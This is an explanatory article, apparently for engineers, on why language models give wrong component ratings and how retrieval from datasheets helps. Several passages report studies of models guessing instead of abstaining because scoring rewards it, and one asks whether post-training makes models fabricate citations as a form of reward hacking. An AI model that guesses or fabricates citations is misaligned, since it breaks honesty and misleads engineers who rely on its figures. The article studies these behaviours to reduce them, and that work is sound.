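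In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8 to 10%, not 40%, and late repetition increased it. The smaller effect is probably the better guide to modern chatbots, because GPT-2 is a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. These hallucination rates were also measured on text the models wrote freely. When the researchers prompted the T5 model for a particular detail, such as a birthday, its accuracy was roughly the same as before the repetition. An engineer's request for a rating is much closer to this kind of prompt than to free writing.

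The experiments support the general link between rare facts and hallucination but don't give a formula for predicting an error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data. They also filled in the biographies at random, so the people didn't share details the way products in a family do. The paper appeared in a journal in February 2026, and its two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala.

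### Whether hallucination is inevitable

This theory does not prove that language models will always hallucinate, though some researchers have argued for that conclusion on other grounds. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) summarises several of the arguments. Two use the theory of computation to show that no computable model can learn every true answer or verify every claim. Another shows that a model has to give up much of the variety in its output to hallucinate below a certain rate.

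In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. A distributor's parts search works in much the same way, returning either a stored value or no result.

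The earlier example shows how a model can avoid errors despite the bound. Suppose 20% of the questions concern ratings the model has never seen. If it guesses evenly among 100 values, it is calibrated and gets 19.8% of all questions wrong. If it instead replies "I don't know" to all of these questions, it makes no errors. But if the training data always gave an answer, the model no longer matches that data, and δ rises to 0.2. The bound then falls below zero and no longer implies any errors.

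The proofs from computation show that every model will face questions it can't answer, but nothing forces a model to answer them. The harder problem is that withholding answers to avoid wrong ones also means withholding correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. Reducing that rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

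A well-calibrated model can still fabricate ratings, because it may report the same confidence in every one. To abstain from false answers without also withholding many correct ones, a model needs higher confidence in its correct answers than in its false ones.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule, declining to answer is never the best choice, because any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero.

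A model that guesses on 1,000 questions about ratings it hasn't learned, each with 100 plausible values, would get about 10 right and 990 wrong. A model that declines every question would make no errors, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it lower. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still has the better expected score whenever the search fails.

Two of OpenAI's models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions.

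| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, with 46 more right answers per 1,000 questions, but it also gave 560 more wrong ones. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Anyone who needs a voltage for a design would therefore be better off with GPT-5-mini.

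Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards to see how common this kind of scoring is. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems.

The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, guessing may score higher than declining to answer. Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response that contains hallucinations or factual errors gets 5 or 6.

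Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence in mid-2025. They acknowledge that some less prominent tests give credit for "I don't know". The survey is good evidence that the best-known scores rewarded guessing at the time, but it can't show how much those scores affected how companies trained their models. Three of the paper's four authors did the work at OpenAI, which can choose its own training rewards regardless of what public leaderboards measure.

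Studies that change the training reward provide more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models credit during reinforcement learning for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without much loss in overall performance, especially in larger models. Developers can therefore train away at least some of the guessing.

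Whether a reward discourages guessing depends on when it gives credit for declining to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a scheme that gives one point for declining an unanswerable question. If the question has an answer, declining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. This would teach a model to decline a question about a part that doesn't exist, but it would not discourage a guess about a real part whose rating the model hasn't learned, because that question has an answer.

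#### Fabricated citations after post-training

Engineers often ask for the standard or clause behind a requirement, so research on fabricated citations is relevant. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after.

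Base models often don't follow instructions, and a response with no citations contains no false ones, so that result doesn't necessarily contradict the view that post-training reduces hallucination. Changing only the prompt is more informative. When asked for citations, the post-trained models fabricated much more, while the original three base models fabricated less, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Part of the increase came from requests for longer answers in general, but an effect specific to citations remained in a comparison with prompts of matching length.

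Naboulsi also trained a simple evaluator on surface features of citations, such as their number, without information about which ones were real. The evaluator preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time. A company that rewarded models this way would encourage fabrication, perhaps without noticing.

Naboulsi concludes that this might be the cause but that the study doesn't prove it. The models may instead have learned to supply whatever a user requests. A preregistered prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest also failed. Settling the matter would require varying the reward for citations during training and checking whether fabrication changed with it.

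### Signals inside the model

Researchers can record an open model's internal activity and alter parts of it to examine what happens as the model starts to answer, which neither theory nor scores show.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. By strengthening particular patterns, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have declined. The patterns therefore help to control whether the model answers.

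This suggests one way a model could come to describe a part that doesn't exist. "NE555FK" begins with one of the most familiar names in electronics. If a model recognises "NE555" but doesn't detect the wrong ending, it may treat the whole part number as known. This is speculation, because Ferrando and colleagues did not study part numbers.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examines why models answer even when their internal activity indicates that a question has no answer. The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, while others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information.

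Nguyen and colleagues compared each model's scores for the first token of its reply. They took the highest score among tokens that would begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin a reply such as "don't know" or "insufficient evidence". They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. These predictions matched the models' behaviour in 97.6% of cases.

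The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they should decline. But on average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin that favoured an answer. The share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

To find out which parts of the models were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates open or closed and noted which ones resisted. Typically, about 5% of a model's parts clearly affected the margin. The researchers call these parts the commit-abstain circuit.

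The parts of the model that promote an answer tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention are more concentrated near the end. By then, the push towards an answer is often too strong for the later parts to reverse.

The abstention-promoting parts also seem to be weaker than the answer-promoting ones. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the answer-promoting parts tenfold, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts a thousandfold still didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable ones. At moderate levels, amplifying the abstention-promoting parts reduced false answers but increased needless refusals, and amplifying the answer-promoting parts did the opposite.

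#### A trained rule for abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to use the circuit's activity to decide whether a model should answer. The network was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone. A similar network that used randomly chosen parts did no better than the margin, so the choice of parts mattered. The best earlier method, which also uses a model's internal activity, averaged about 79%.

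Most of the 12.2-point improvement came from fewer needless refusals, as the share of answerable questions that the models declined fell from 32% to 12.7%. The published averages are consistent with a test split equally between answerable and unanswerable questions. If the test was split that way, the models answered about 25% of the unanswerable questions, down from about 30%, which is a modest improvement for an engineer worried about fabricated ratings.

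The network also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not seen in training. The researchers got similar results with two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the pattern is general, though none of the questions were about engineering.

The study also covers only one of the two situations an engineer is likely to face. A better rule for abstaining could help when a question has no answer, such as one about the supply voltage of a nonexistent part. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to questions about real but obscure chips, which a datasheet can answer even if the model never learned the value. Their rule also needs access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

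## Whether numbers are less reliable than prose, and why

The theory in the previous section treats a birthday, a book title and a voltage rating alike. A model that never learned the answer has to guess or decline. Yet people often single out numbers, and warn that models make more confident errors with them than with prose. The warning mixes two claims about models with a third idea that could explain why people believe both:

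- Models get numbers wrong more often.
- Models are surer of wrong numbers than of other wrong answers.
- Wrong numbers are only easier to catch, because a sentence can be too vague to be false.

### Whether models get numbers wrong more often

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, compared types of fact directly. They took 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, with 500 of each of four types. They turned each fact into a plain question, such as "When was Albert Einstein born?", and gave the models no documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o had these results in English:

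| Type of fact | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations (people, organisations) | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantities (measurements) | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |
| Overall, as published | 22.4% | 74.9% | 2.5% |

Of the four answer types, measurements are the closest to a rating, and GPT-4o got them wrong about half as often as dates or relations. But dates are numbers too, and the average error rate is about 25% for the two numeric types and about 22% for the other two. Knowing that an answer is a number therefore helps very little in predicting whether it is right.

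The table's English rows may each rest on fewer than 500 questions, because the 500 facts of each type covered three groups of languages. Even with a third as many questions, the gap between dates and quantities would be nearly four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The published overall error rate is slightly below 23.8%, the plain average of the four rows, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

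A bigger limitation is that these are encyclopedia facts, and GPT-4o's training data may have included more about the measurements than about the dates. Its overall error rate rose to 44.1% for facts in the least-resourced group of languages, which suggests that familiarity matters at least as much as the type of answer. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and similar breakdowns for newer models are hard to find.

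An older benchmark, however, suggests that numbers are less reliable. *DefAn* (Rahman, Usman and colleagues, 2024) tested six models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on about 75,000 prompts. All six had reported error rates of 100% on Australian census figures and at least 88% on university rankings. On Oscar winners, GPT-3.5 was wrong only 10 to 19% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models do much worse with specific numbers, but their questions differed in subject as well as in type of answer. One census question was how many children under five lived in New South Wales in 2001. Few web pages mention that figure, whereas thousands name the winner of the Oscar for best actor. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models did worse because the answers were numbers or because the facts were obscure.

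The benchmark also counts mathematics as a numeric subject and reports error rates of 97% or more for it. The marking probably rejected some correct answers, because the problems include finding the area of a square field with 13-metre sides, which GPT-3.5 could surely solve. Calculation is also a different skill from recall. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests everyday calculations, found hallucinations and refusals in at most 1% of answers. Most errors were slips in rounding or arithmetic.

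*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) also uses categories that don't distinguish a miscalculated number from a misremembered one. In real conversations, the hallucination rate was 60% for "Math & Number Problems" and 60% for dates and calendars, compared with 31.4% for all 800 responses.

The share of hallucinations that involve numbers doesn't show how often numbers are wrong, because it also depends on how many statements contain numbers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of 59 confirmed hallucinations, but medical guidelines are full of thresholds. If half of all the checkable statements contained one, those statements would have been slightly more reliable than the rest.

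#### Stricter marking for numbers

Some of the apparent weakness with numbers comes from how answers are marked. SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions from the previous section, originally required a number to be correct to the last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version, instead accepts a range, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.

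That change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. The score covers the whole test, but only the numeric questions changed, so the improvement on those must have been larger. (The score is an F1, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.)

The acceptable error in a specification depends on how it will be used, while a name rarely gets or needs any leeway. Rounding the NE555's thermal resistance from 125.4 to 125°C per watt does no harm, but giving its maximum operating voltage as 18 V instead of 16 V is too large an error.

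The evidence shows that models do very badly on obscure, exact figures, as many ratings are, but not that they get numbers wrong more often than comparable facts in words. The better reason to distrust a rating that a model recalls from memory is that few documents contain it. The gap between tables and written provisions in *AECBench* could have the same cause.

### Whether models are surer of wrong numbers

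One way to measure a model's confidence in a number is to ask it for a range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) did this with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, in this case 10¹³. The main models tested were small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

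On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true value only 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly helped, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show. The third column is calculated from the theory explained below.

| Confidence requested | Truth inside the range the model wrote | Prediction of the theory, with β = 0.65 | Truth inside a range built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
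| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with what they call a perception tunnel. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports a wide range of answers. Each time the model answers, it uses only one continuous slice of that range and treats the slice as the whole. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between attempts.

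A 99% range then covers 99% of the slice. If β is 0.65, that is only about 64% of the full spread, however much confidence the user asks for. The predictions in the table match GPT-4o-mini's results fairly well, but they also assume the full spread is accurate. Epstein and colleagues present the theory as an assumption, and other explanations could produce the same plateau.

As a remedy, the theory suggests asking the model for the same range many times. For 99% confidence, the user would take the 0.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 99.5th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these two values approach the correct ends of the full spread as the number of attempts grows.

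The last column of the table shows ranges that the researchers built from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to different answers, rather than the ranges it wrote. The constructed ranges contained the true value much more often, so the probabilities held information about the model's uncertainty that its written ranges left out. Many commercial services don't give users enough of these probabilities to build such ranges.

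#### Correcting the ranges with known answers

Conformal prediction corrects overconfident ranges without any theory of what caused them. It needs a set of questions with known answers, and it works like this:

1. Have the model give a range from *L* to *U* for each of *n* questions whose true answer *y* is known.
2. Score each range by how far the truth lies outside it: *s* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*). The score is negative if the truth is inside.
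3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Choose the acceptable share of misses, α, and pick the score in position *k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Call this score *q*.
4. For every new question, extend the model's range by *q* at both ends, giving *L* − *q* to *U* + *q*.

Suppose an engineer has 99 chips with known maximum supply voltages and accepts a 10% miss rate. Then *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th score is 6 V, a new range of 15 to 18 V widens by 6 V at each end, to 9 to 24 V.

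At least 90% of the corrected ranges should contain the true value, as long as the new questions resemble the ones used for the correction. (The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information.) An engineer who used popular timers for the correction and then asked about obscure sensors would lose the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average across questions, so we can't tell from it which ranges miss the true value.

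In FermiEval, the correction brought all the main models close to their stated confidence. Epstein and colleagues also scored each range with a penalty that grows with its width and with how far it misses the true answer. At 99% confidence, the correction cut the average penalty by 59%. A corrected range can still be too wide to use. When answers are in powers of ten, a *q* of 2 divides the lower end by 100 and multiplies the upper end by 100.

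Extending every range by a fixed amount also works poorly for ratings, because they run from millivolts to kilovolts. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) used a version that scales with the width of each range. They divided the distance between the model's best estimate and the truth by the width of the range, and picked *q* from those ratios. Each new range then extended *q* times the original width on either side of the estimate.

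In their study, overconfidence persisted in much stronger models. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the truth only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. More reasoning effort produced wider ranges but didn't make them significantly more reliable.

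The correction again brought most results close to 95%. It widens the range around an estimate, which may be enough to include the true value, but it doesn't change the estimate itself. On one set of American health questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

Neither study tests recall. FermiEval asks for rough estimates, and Hobor and colleagues deliberately chose statistics that published sources don't state. Recalling a rating is different because the uncertainty is often between a few separate values. A model might assign high probability to both 16 V and 18 V for the NE555, and a range that includes 17 V would represent that uncertainty poorly.

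#### Comparing numbers with words

These results show that models are overconfident in their numbers, but not that they are more confident in numbers than in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found similar overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. The researchers presented each of four options as the model's own answer and asked how confident the model was in it. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%. When the same options were presented as the user's, the totals were lower, at about 135% to 243%.

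The FactNet results also give no sign that GPT-4o is especially confident about numbers. It declined 2.4 to 2.6% of questions of every type, including those about people and dates, although its error rate ranged from 13 to 34% across types.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested how a model expresses confidence when it should be uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it used a numeric scale. These results concern confidence scores, so they don't show whether numeric answers are less reliable than prose. An engineer who asks for a confidence score from 1 to 5 should expect too many 5s, whether the answer is a voltage or a manufacturer's name.

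A fair test of the second claim would compare the model's confidence in its wrong answers about numeric and verbal facts that are equally common in the training data. Without such a test, the claim remains unproven.

### Whether wrong numbers are only easier to catch

Suppose a model has narrowed a chip's maximum supply voltage to six equally likely values that are common in similar parts: 5.5, 16, 18, 30, 36 and 40 V. If it writes "36 V maximum", it will be wrong five times out of six. The phrase "suits low-voltage supplies" would be very hard to prove wrong, because an electrician may use "low voltage" for anything up to 1,000 V AC, while a chip designer may mean 3.3 V.

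The model has the same information in both cases. Its measured error rate drops from 83% to almost zero because the second sentence doesn't answer the question. That sentence can still do harm, since a reader might take it as permission to connect a 5.5 V part to a 24 V supply. Anyone with the datasheet could refute the first sentence in a minute.

Experiments on other facts confirm that the level of detail affects the score. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) found that models tend to give specific answers that are often incorrect. Matching the level of detail to the model's uncertainty raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points when less specific answers also counted as correct. The improvement was larger for rare subjects. *Granuscore* (2026) notes that people, too, often prefer a coarser description when they are uncertain.

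A coarse answer can be correct but useless. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model's answers with generic ones such as "an author". It also ranks a correct answer above an abstention, an abstention above a wrong answer, and a more specific correct answer above a vaguer one. By that standard, "at least 16 V" is a good answer about the chip if it is true. It tells someone with a 12 V supply all they need to know, whereas "suits low-voltage supplies" is closer to a generic answer.

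Vague answers can also be hard for people and programs to mark consistently. Haas and colleagues describe a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The expected answer was 7. The model replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there for a very long time. The automatic marker was inconsistent about whether this counted as an attempt.

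#### Checking a number and noticing it

A precise number is easy to check against a source, but a reader may still not notice that it is wrong. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted errors in Japanese newspaper articles and asked GPT-5.4 to find them without any sources. At word level, it found 39% of the errors, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong.

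GPT-5.4 was relatively good at detecting wrong units and wrong numbers of digits. These errors often produce absurd results, such as a record human body weight of 635 g instead of 635 kg, but models rarely make them. Iwamoto and colleagues examined 375 hallucinated answers to numeric questions in HaluEval, an earlier collection, and found that most had the same number of digits as the correct answer. Writing "36 V" instead of "16 V" would fit this pattern and wouldn't look odd. Researchers had deliberately induced the hallucinations in HaluEval, so natural ones may differ.

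Asking a question again can sometimes expose a guess. Rahman and colleagues worded each of their non-mathematical questions in 15 ways. On the census questions, every model had a consistency score of 0.07, or about one in fifteen, which is the score for giving a different number every time. On questions about Oscar winners, Gemini scored 0.89 or higher. A population figure has many digits, so repeated guesses are likely to differ, but a model choosing between 16 V and 18 V could easily repeat the same wrong value.

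This idea has the best support of the three, though precision makes a wrong value easy to refute only for someone who has the datasheet open. To everyone else, it may just make the answer look well informed.

### Why a model picks a particular wrong number

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for numeric errors. Some have experimental support, but few of the experiments test recall of a printed value, and several of the mechanisms also apply to words.

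The simplest explanation is the way the question is asked. "What is the maximum supply voltage?" calls for a number, so the natural reply leaves no room for a hedge, and most tests also reward guessing. Yona's results support this explanation, because the same models scored much higher when they were allowed to give a less specific answer.

Further training can make a model invent figures far more often. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) measured this before and after training a model on financial material. The rate of the most obvious kind, invented amounts of money, rose from 5.4% to 82.5%, and then to 90.8% with added training in numerical skills. A company that trained a model on its own datasheets might get a similar result, although the study didn't test this.

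Another explanation is that each right value has many plausible wrong ones. This is the reasoning behind the arbitrary-facts bound, and it applies equally to people's names, which may be why GPT-4o did almost as badly on relations as on dates. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. The study added up GPT-4.1's confidence in its own answer and in ten alternatives. The total was higher when the model's answer was wrong, so it rated more of the alternatives as plausible in those cases. A high total can therefore warn of an error, but the result doesn't show that numbers have more plausible alternatives than names.

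#### Digits and tokens

Models may also prefer certain digits. In many real collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability of a first digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a similar pattern in a 22-terabyte collection of training text.

They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models still wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. When that model made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. The preference appeared mainly in the models' last layers, in neurons that favoured particular digits.

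To test whether this caused errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1. This corrected between 0.2 and 5% of all answers, depending on the model and task, but it also made some correct answers wrong. On one set of equations, 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers became correct, but its accuracy rose by only 0.68 percentage points, so more than 4% must have become wrong. Across all the tests, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 points.

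The preference for small digits therefore seems real, but its effect on accuracy looks small. Shao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the training text causes it, and they tested arithmetic, not recall. The preference might not even hurt accuracy for components. In the resistor series from the previous section, four of the twelve values start with 1, close to the 30% that Benford's law predicts, so a model that guesses a small first digit for a resistor is more likely to be right than one that guesses a large one.

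Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, may also make numbers less reliable. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Tokenisers split text by how often character sequences occur together, not by their mathematical meaning, so 9.11 may become "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". The model then goes wrong because eleven is greater than nine. This could matter to an engineer who asks whether a 9.11 mm part fits a 9.9 mm gap. However, the error is in comparing numbers, so it is not evidence that models misremember them.

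#### Near misses and lost conditions

Product families and regular series explain wrong ratings more convincingly, because they contain false values that resemble the true one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested whether models could reject false statements about rankings that change every week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rejected entries from neighbouring weeks less often than random false claims. GPT-5.4 was especially likely to confuse entries from earlier weeks with the correct ones. If the same happens with datasheets, models would have more trouble recognising a wrong value from an old revision than one from an unrelated part.

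The errors in FactNet fit this explanation. Of GPT-4o's and Qwen's wrong answers, 34% involved confusion between entities, such as related ones with similar names. Only 14% were fabrications with no clear source of confusion. Confusing the NE555 with the SE555 would be the same kind of mistake. It isn't specific to numbers, since a model could also confuse two people.

A model can also give a value that belongs to the right subject but misstate what it describes. Another 28% of the errors in FactNet were substituted dates, such as the date of someone's death in place of their birth. The equivalent error for a chip is giving an absolute maximum in place of an operating limit.

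Models get numbers wrong even when they have the source in front of them. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 summarise companies' annual reports, and checked every number in 20 summaries from each model. The models got about 4 to 6% of the numbers wrong. The most common error for all three was putting a real number in the wrong context, such as presenting a profit of 75 million as a debt.

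The percentages correspond to only about four to six such errors per model, so the ranking of error types is tentative. All three models are also now old. GPT-4 had no invented numbers in the sample, but about 3% of its numbers were in the wrong context. A check that only confirmed that each number appeared somewhere in the report would have missed these errors.

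## Giving the model the datasheet or the standard

A model that has the source text in its context doesn't have to recall a rating from its weights. For a single part, an engineer can paste the right page of the datasheet into the chat. A company with thousands of datasheets and standards needs software to find that page, which is what retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does. The usual procedure is to obtain the right document, parse it into text, split it into passages, index them, retrieve the ones that fit a question, and have the model answer from them with a citation.

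Any of these steps can go wrong, and later steps rarely reveal the error. For example, a user might ask, "What is the highest supply voltage I can design for with an NE555?" The answer is 16 V, but the datasheet also lists 18 V, both as the chip's absolute maximum and as the SE555's operating limit, so a system can find the right datasheet and still give the wrong number.

### Obtaining the right document

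The safest source is usually the website of the manufacturer or standards body. A distributor's copy may be easier to find, but it could be an old revision, such as the 2008 NE555 datasheet, which lists an outdated thermal resistance.

Old documents can even appear above new ones in search results. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with South Korea's fire-safety code, which a 2022 reform replaced with two new codes. Commercial search engines often still rank pages of the old code first because people have clicked on them so much over the years. SearchFireSafety, the paper's test of how well models answer questions about this law, avoids the problem by taking everything from the government's legal database as it stood on 30 April 2025. A company could build its library the same way, but it would have to keep updating it.

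A model can give the wrong values for a component if it uses a similar part's datasheet. *Advanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Parameter Extraction from Documents Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes D2S-FLOW, a system that collects the values needed to simulate a circuit. It first identifies the part's own datasheet and then searches only there. If the part number matches nothing in the library, the system looks for similar spellings, measured by the number of single-character changes.

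Accepting near matches for part numbers helps with typing errors, but NE555 and SE555 differ by only one character and have different operating limits. The system should therefore offer a near match as a suggestion for the user to confirm. Chen and colleagues' system shows the user a list of likely documents.

A web search for a paid standard may find only its title and scope, along with other people's summaries, which can be wrong. For example, a model that found the article on the AI-written insulation specification could repeat the reviewers' mistake about Type II foam and cite a real source for it. Buying the standard may not help, because the licence may forbid uploading a copy. Direct measurements of how often models repeat mistakes from such summaries are hard to find.

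### Parsing text and tables

Software can extract text directly from many PDFs, but scanned pages need optical character recognition, which turns images of letters into text. Tables are harder because simple extraction could turn the NE555's operating limits into "NE555 SE555 4.5 4.5 16 18 V", which no longer shows clearly which limit belongs to which chip. Datasheets also contain plots, and reading accurate values from their curves takes specialised methods, according to *Automated HEMT Model Construction from Datasheets...* (2025), a paper on transistor models.

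One way to preserve a table's meaning is to rewrite it as sentences. In *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Sobhan and Haque (2025) used software to find each table and convert it to HTML. A language model then described every row in words, and the system indexed these descriptions alongside the original document.

Another language model scored the answers to 50 questions, 35 of them about technical documents, at 94% for faithfulness, which here means agreement with the retrieved text. Sobhan and Haque also compared their system with ordinary RAG, but on only five questions, only one of which came from a table. Their system scored 87% and ordinary RAG scored 56%.

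One of their examples shows how this method can introduce errors. A table of cable insulation lists *k* values such as 2.3 for XLPE, a common cable plastic, and 5.8 for PVC. The model described *k* as thermal conductivity, but it is almost certainly the dielectric constant, because these values are many times too high for the thermal conductivity of such plastics. An answer that repeated the wrong label would still score well for faithfulness because it would agree with the retrieved text.

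*AECBench*, the test on Chinese building codes, gives better evidence that parsing matters, because models interpreted tables far more accurately from experts' descriptions than from automatically converted HTML. Sobhan and Haque's descriptions are generated automatically, so there is no reason to expect them to work as well as the experts' did.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ManuRAG*, tested several ways of handling tables and figures by having GPT-4o answer 1,515 questions about a manufacturing textbook. The best version of their system turned tables and figures into text before indexing them.

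| | Mathematical problems | Multiple choice | Review questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the book, reasoning step by step | 56.2% | 78.6% | 40.5% |
| Ordinary RAG, using only the book's raw text | 59.5% | 85.2% | 45.5% |
| Best version of ManuRAG | 62.0% | 87.6% | 45.8% |

The scores combine the share of an answer's claims that match the official solution with the share of the solution's claims that appear in the answer. Giving the model any text from the book helped on all three kinds of question. Better handling of tables and figures added about 2.5 points on the first two kinds and almost nothing on the third, which depended mainly on prose.

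One of the problems is to find the temperature at which a steel shaft 25.00 mm in diameter shrinks to 24.98 mm. The solution needs a formula from the text and a coefficient of thermal expansion from a table. Ordinary RAG retrieved the formula but not the table, and gave −48.39°C instead of −46.67°C. That answer implies a coefficient of about 11.7 millionths per degree, whereas the table gives 12 for steel. The figure presumably came from GPT-4o's weights. An engineer could easily miss this kind of error, because the formula did come from the book.

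Adding documents can also make answers worse. A version of ManuRAG that searched text and images in separate databases scored only 19.1% on the mathematical problems. Poor retrieval can't fully explain the low score. This version retrieved less than a third of the information needed, but two others retrieved even less and scored above 55%.

### Dividing and indexing the text

The simplest way to divide a document is into passages of fixed length. Sobhan and Haque used 512 tokens. Dividing by length can separate a table from its title, column headings or footnotes. In the example from *AECBench*, a passage that ended before the footnote would give 35 mm of concrete cover instead of 40. Li and colleagues let neighbouring passages overlap, which helps only if the overlap includes the missing part.

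Chae and colleagues instead split the text at the law's own divisions, such as articles and paragraphs, and put the title of the law at the start of each passage. For a datasheet, this would mean keeping each table whole, with its footnotes, and labelling it with the part number, document number and revision. Someone would still need to check the labels, because the NE555's datasheet has a misprinted heading, "NA556, NE556", that would cause the thermal resistance to be listed under the wrong chips.

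An index makes the passages searchable, either by their words or by their meaning. BM25, a standard keyword method, gives each passage this score for a question:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / [*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *bL*/*L*_avg)]

- The sum covers every word *t* that appears in both the question and the passage.
- *f* measures how often the word occurs in the passage.
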